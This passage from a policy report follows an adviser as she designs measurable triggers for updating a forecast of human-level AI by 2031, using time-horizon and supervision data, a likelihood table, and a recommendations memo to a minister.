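The 50% trigger could be close, depending on how a government defines it. A straight line through Anthropic's figures for work that AI does with only high-level supervision reaches 50% in January 2027 (calculated). But another company might define supervision differently. Outsiders also could not check Anthropic's count or much of the evidence behind METR's assessment, because Anthropic withheld that evidence to avoid helping competitors. A government that wants to use this trigger needs its own confidential access to the data.

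Triggers also have to state how reliable AI must be. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article about OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the company's agents finish without help 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Naam's figures imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI at an 80% success rate (calculated). A trigger of "two-hour research tasks" would therefore be nearly met if it required a 50% success rate, but very far off if it required 80%.

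The time-horizon scale can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also keeps changing its tasks, so a trigger should name the version of the test it refers to. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

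Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and many tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. These are good reasons not to write a law that bans a technology as soon as a score passes 90%, but weaker reasons against agreeing beforehand on how much a result should change the forecast. The adviser can agree to that and leave the response to ministers.

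She asks Ruth and Paul to help her write three triggers, all with a deadline of the end of 2027. Starting again from her 40% chance of fast progress, she works out what each would do to her 20% (the likelihoods are assumed and the last two columns calculated):

| Trigger | Likely if fast | Likely if slow | Forecast if met | Forecast if not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public model meets Epoch AI's staff standard on half of its late-2026 tasks | 60% | 20% | 27% | 16% |
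| Two companies show outside checkers that AI does over half of their research with only high-level supervision | 70% | 25% | 26% | 15% |
| Robots do routine lifting and cleaning in ordinary hospitals for no more than a worker's wage | 30% | 8% | 28% | 18% |

No model met Epoch's standard in Hong's November test. The first trigger keeps the task list fixed because dropping tasks that AI has mastered could hide its progress. The third is there because Paul's definition includes physical work, which the other two barely test.

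Once Ruth and Paul have agreed to the likelihoods, neither can easily reinterpret the outcome. If either exaggerates how strongly the evidence will favour them, the forecast will move further against them if it doesn't. If Paul insists that fast progress would make the first trigger 90% likely and the trigger is not met, the adviser's forecast would fall to 12% instead of 16%. If Ruth insists that slow progress would make the trigger only 2% likely and it is met, the forecast would rise to 34% instead of 27% (all forecasts calculated).

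The adviser should not multiply the three results, because better AI models would help with all of them. Her two hypotheses cap her forecast at 35%, so she will have to reconsider that cap if all three triggers are met. The forecasts in the table also don't account for the passage of time, and by 2028 a year without human-level AI would itself lower the chance that it arrives by the end of 2031.

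### The advice to the government

Her note to the minister begins by defining the event: by the end of 2031, AI will be able to do the tasks that fill most of the country's paid hours. She puts the chance at about one in five, says reasonable defaults range from 8% to 40%, and adds that a later date is more likely than not.

She recommends starting the tracking team and the security work immediately. The income-support law should go to parliament in 2027, together with a simpler payment scheme in case human-level AI arrives before the full system is ready. She supports binding rules for AI companies only if they expire after three years, because at 20% the case for permanent rules depends on small differences in guesses about their costs. She advises against mass retraining for now and suggests using job and wage figures to decide on it later.

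She schedules a review every three months because Sarma and colleagues think yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative AI might come in the late 2020s. She puts the table of triggers in an annex, with the likelihoods that Ruth and Paul accepted, so that whoever has her job at the end of 2027 can find it.
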